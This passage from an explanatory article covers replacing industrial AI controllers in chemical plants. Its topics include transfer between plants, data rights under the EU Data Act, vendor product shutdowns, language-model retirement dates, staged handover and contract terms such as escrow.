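With the translation, the twin behaves exactly like the original up to 162 °C. At that temperature its valve is fully open, which is only enough to hold the temperature steady in the worst disturbance. The translation can't make up for the missing cooling capacity, so if something pushes the twin to 168 °C during that disturbance, it stays there, while the original would cool by 3 degrees a minute.

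A controller that only chooses setpoints is easier to move, because the integral term of the twin's PID loop brings the valve to the required opening (80%). But with the gains used earlier, that loop takes about 2.4 times as long to settle as the original, so an AI that learned to wait ten minutes between setpoint changes would make each change before the previous one had taken full effect.

### Moving controllers in research

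*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* describes a fusion controller that ran unchanged on four simulated reconstructions of its device and removed the initial position error on each in about 10 to 19 milliseconds. This controller included an integral term. In one of the transfers, ordinary PID tracked the target more accurately than a learned controller without an integral term. A buyer should therefore ask whether a controller transferred successfully because of its learning or because of its integral term. The four reconstructions came from one device, so they were probably more alike than two chemical plants would be.

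Moving a controller to a harder problem usually takes more training. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes controllers that AI agents write as program code. The researchers moved one from a simulated flow around a cylinder to a less orderly flow. It scored −0.618 unchanged and 0.243 after a limited further search. Another controller's score rose from 0.497 to 0.694.

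One adapted controller differed from its original in only a few constants, so an engineer could see what had changed. It needed about 500 further trial runs to beat the best reinforcement-learning controller. A simulator can run that many trials quickly, but on a plant where each trial is a four-hour shift, they would take 2,000 hours.

A plant that can't get the old controller may still have records of its past operation. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes learning a starting controller from historical data across several operating modes, without the old controller's weights. But a well-controlled reactor rarely reaches 168 °C, so its records contain few examples of what to do at that temperature, and engineers have to add them from a simulator.

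### Who owns what the controller learned

The vendor usually contributes the method and the software, and the plant contributes the data and carries the risk of the trial. Both have a reasonable claim to the result, so the contract should set out each side's rights. One fair division is that the vendor keeps the general method, while the plant may run the version trained on its data for as long as it likes at that site.

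Vendors have commercial reasons to prevent copying, since a customer could install a free copy at a second plant or give it to a competitor. They also have a safety reason, as the twin reactor shows. But a lock that prevents all copying also prevents backups, so the contract should allow backups and restrict where the plant may use them.

A thief may be able to copy a controller from its logs, without the weights. Two log entries, 40% at 160 °C and 50% at 162 °C, are enough to work out the original proportional rule. The same principle applies to a neural network, though copying one takes far more records. The logs therefore need protection as well as the model file.

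A stolen model exposes the plant because an attacker can experiment on it. The original proportional rule is so simple that anybody can calculate that a false reading of 152 °C shuts the valve. If the controller is instead a network that takes 50 readings, an attacker with a copy can try millions of false combinations on a private computer without setting off an alarm. The plant should therefore test its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker has a copy. The example reactor's independent trip would still work in that case.

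### What the EU Data Act gives the plant

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), these products include industrial machinery, and the right applies from 12 September 2025. A duty to design products so that users can access the data started a year later. The Act also covers services that send commands to a product and affect how it behaves, as many AI controllers do.

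The plant can demand readings such as temperature and flow, with their time stamps, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. It can demand information that the supplier derives from those readings with proprietary algorithms only if the contract says so. The plant can therefore get the data it needs to train a replacement, but probably not the old controller's weights.

The plant may pass the data to another supplier. The Act prohibits using the data to develop a competing connected product, but not to develop a new service, and a replacement AI controller would probably count as a new service. The old supplier may use the plant's non-personal data only under a contract with the plant, so the plant can refuse to let the supplier use those data to train controllers for other customers.

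The right is limited. Suppliers can demand confidentiality measures for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to disclose them. According to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, products made by micro or small enterprises are also exempt from the duty to provide data. A buyer may therefore have the weakest legal rights against a small start-up, which may also be more likely to go out of business.

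If the controller runs as a cloud service, the Act adds a right to switch. The supplier may require at most two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days during which the service continues. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate, which could give engineers time to test the replacement. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching, although largely custom-built services are exempt from that ban. These switching rules do not cover software that runs only on the plant's own computers.

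EU lawmakers may change some of this. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes amendments that would make it easier for suppliers to refuse requests that might expose trade secrets to countries with weak protection. The amendments would also exempt services adapted to one customer from most switching duties if the contract was signed by 12 September 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

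### When the vendor changes direction

According to startup.ch, NNAISENSE started in 2014 to build neural networks for industrial inspection, modelling and control. It launched ARC, its general AI controller, in November 2022. On 2 October 2025, ACATIS announced that it had bought the whole company, which would develop its "Large Investing Model" exclusively for ACATIS. The announcement doesn't mention ARC. A factory that bought ARC at launch would have seen its supplier turn to fund management in less than three years. The supplier didn't go bankrupt, so a contract that protected the customer only against insolvency would not have helped.

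A large supplier can drop a product too. Microsoft presented Project Bonsai as a service that let engineers without AI expertise build controllers for industrial systems. Engineers in the chemicals business of SCG, a Thai company, did much of the coding for their own Bonsai project. OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* reported on 26 October 2023 that Microsoft had dropped Bonsai.

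The exact closure dates are uncertain. Binance (2023), repeating another outlet's report, says official support ended on 19 October. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse Team* reports that Microsoft had earlier closed a team "known internally as Project Bonsai", four months after forming it in October 2022. Both reports can be right if Microsoft closed the team first and the service later.

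It is also unclear how much notice Bonsai's customers received. Microsoft's *Product End of Support & Retirements* promises at least 12 months' notice for services under its "Modern Policy", but Bonsai may not have been covered. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* quotes Microsoft as saying that it was working closely with customers on a transition, but the quote is about AirSim, a simulator that Microsoft closed soon afterward.

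### When the model retires

Plants commonly run for decades, but commercial language models last a year or two. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o, the type of model that ran the greenhouse described earlier.

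| Model version | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

At these rates, a plant that runs for 30 years would replace its model between 12 and 26 times. Each model would also provide little evidence from operation. If a plant ran Sonnet 4.5 for the model's entire 14 months without a dangerous failure, the 3/t rule would support only the claim that the model fails dangerously less than about 2.6 times a year.

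The retirement date can also depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 23 August. Training an OpenAI model on the plant's own procedures doesn't keep it available for longer, because OpenAI shuts down the trained version together with the model it is based on.

The replacement may not accept the same settings. Engineers could once reduce a Claude model's randomness with the temperature setting, but Anthropic has removed it from the newest version of its programming interface and suggests written instructions instead. A plant that relied on low randomness would have to repeat its consistency tests.

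A plant can choose when to replace its model, rather than being forced to when the model is retired, if it runs one whose weights it can download and keep. It then has to maintain the computers and fix security problems itself.

### Replacing the controller in steps

The engineers first make sure that the old controller, its licence and its computer will remain available, and that the plant can run without either AI. The new controller then runs in shadow mode while the old one moves the valve.

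The average difference between the old and new controllers' commands can be small even when some of the differences matter. Suppose that over a week, the commands differ by 2 points of valve opening for 10,000 minutes and by 25 points for 80 minutes. The average difference is only 2.2 points. But the 25-point differences occurred when the reactor reached 166 °C, where the old controller commanded 70% and the new one 45%. In the worst disturbance, the reactor cools by 2 °C a minute at 70% and warms by 0.5 °C a minute at 45%. The command filter would allow both commands, since its minimum at 166 °C is 42%. Engineers should therefore sort the differences by temperature and investigate each large one.

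Authority can then pass to the new controller gradually while both are running:

**valve opening = old command + (new command − old command), with the difference limited to ±d**

Suppose the old controller follows u = 40 + 5e on a clean reactor, and the new one's cooling output is always too low. In the worst disturbance, the reactor settles at 162 °C under the old controller alone, and at no more than 163 °C with d = 5, 166 °C with d = 20 and 168 °C with d = 30. A d of 40 would allow 170 °C, so the engineers stop at 30 and give the new controller full authority only after it has passed every earlier step. From then on, the filter and the trip have to protect the reactor without help from the old controller.

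Two weeks in a simulator, two in shadow mode and three two-week steps add up to ten weeks, longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. A plant that uses such a model should therefore start testing the next one before it receives notice. The old controller should stay ready until the new one has been through a summer, a start-up and a cleaning of the cooling system, if the supplier allows it.

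Finally, the engineers archive the old controller, including all the parts in the first table and a computer image that can still run it, because an investigator may need it years later. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that helps the investigator only if Anthropic also provides a way to run them. The engineers then erase the controller from the live system, cancel its accounts and check that commands sent through its old connection no longer move the valve.

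### Terms to agree before buying

Most of this depends on rights that a buyer has to negotiate before signing. One is escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the software and releases it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs.

| Term | What the buyer should ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Escrow | The weights, the code and instructions for rebuilding the controller, with release if the supplier is sold, changes business or ends the product, as well as if it goes bankrupt |
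| Export format | Readings, commands and software versions with time stamps, in a format that other software can open |
| Use of records | Permission to train a replacement on the old controller's commands |
| Support period | A fixed end date, and notice longer than a full replacement takes |
| Continued use | The right to run the last version after support ends, without an online licence check |
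| Overlap | The right to run the old and new controllers side by side |
| Erasure | Deletion of the plant's data, and a statement of which other models have trained on them |

Erasing the data doesn't remove what the supplier's other models have already learned from it, so a buyer who doesn't want those models trained on its data has to rule that out in the contract from the start. The Bundesnetzagentur points to the European Commission's non-binding model contract terms on data access and use, which can serve as a first draft.

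If the product is an agent built on another company's language model, the supplier can't put the model's weights in escrow because it doesn't have them. The buyer should then ask which other model the supplier has tested as a substitute. When any product comes with an escrow deposit, the plant's engineers should rebuild the controller from the deposit once before they depend on it, because a missing file is much easier to get while the supplier is still in business.
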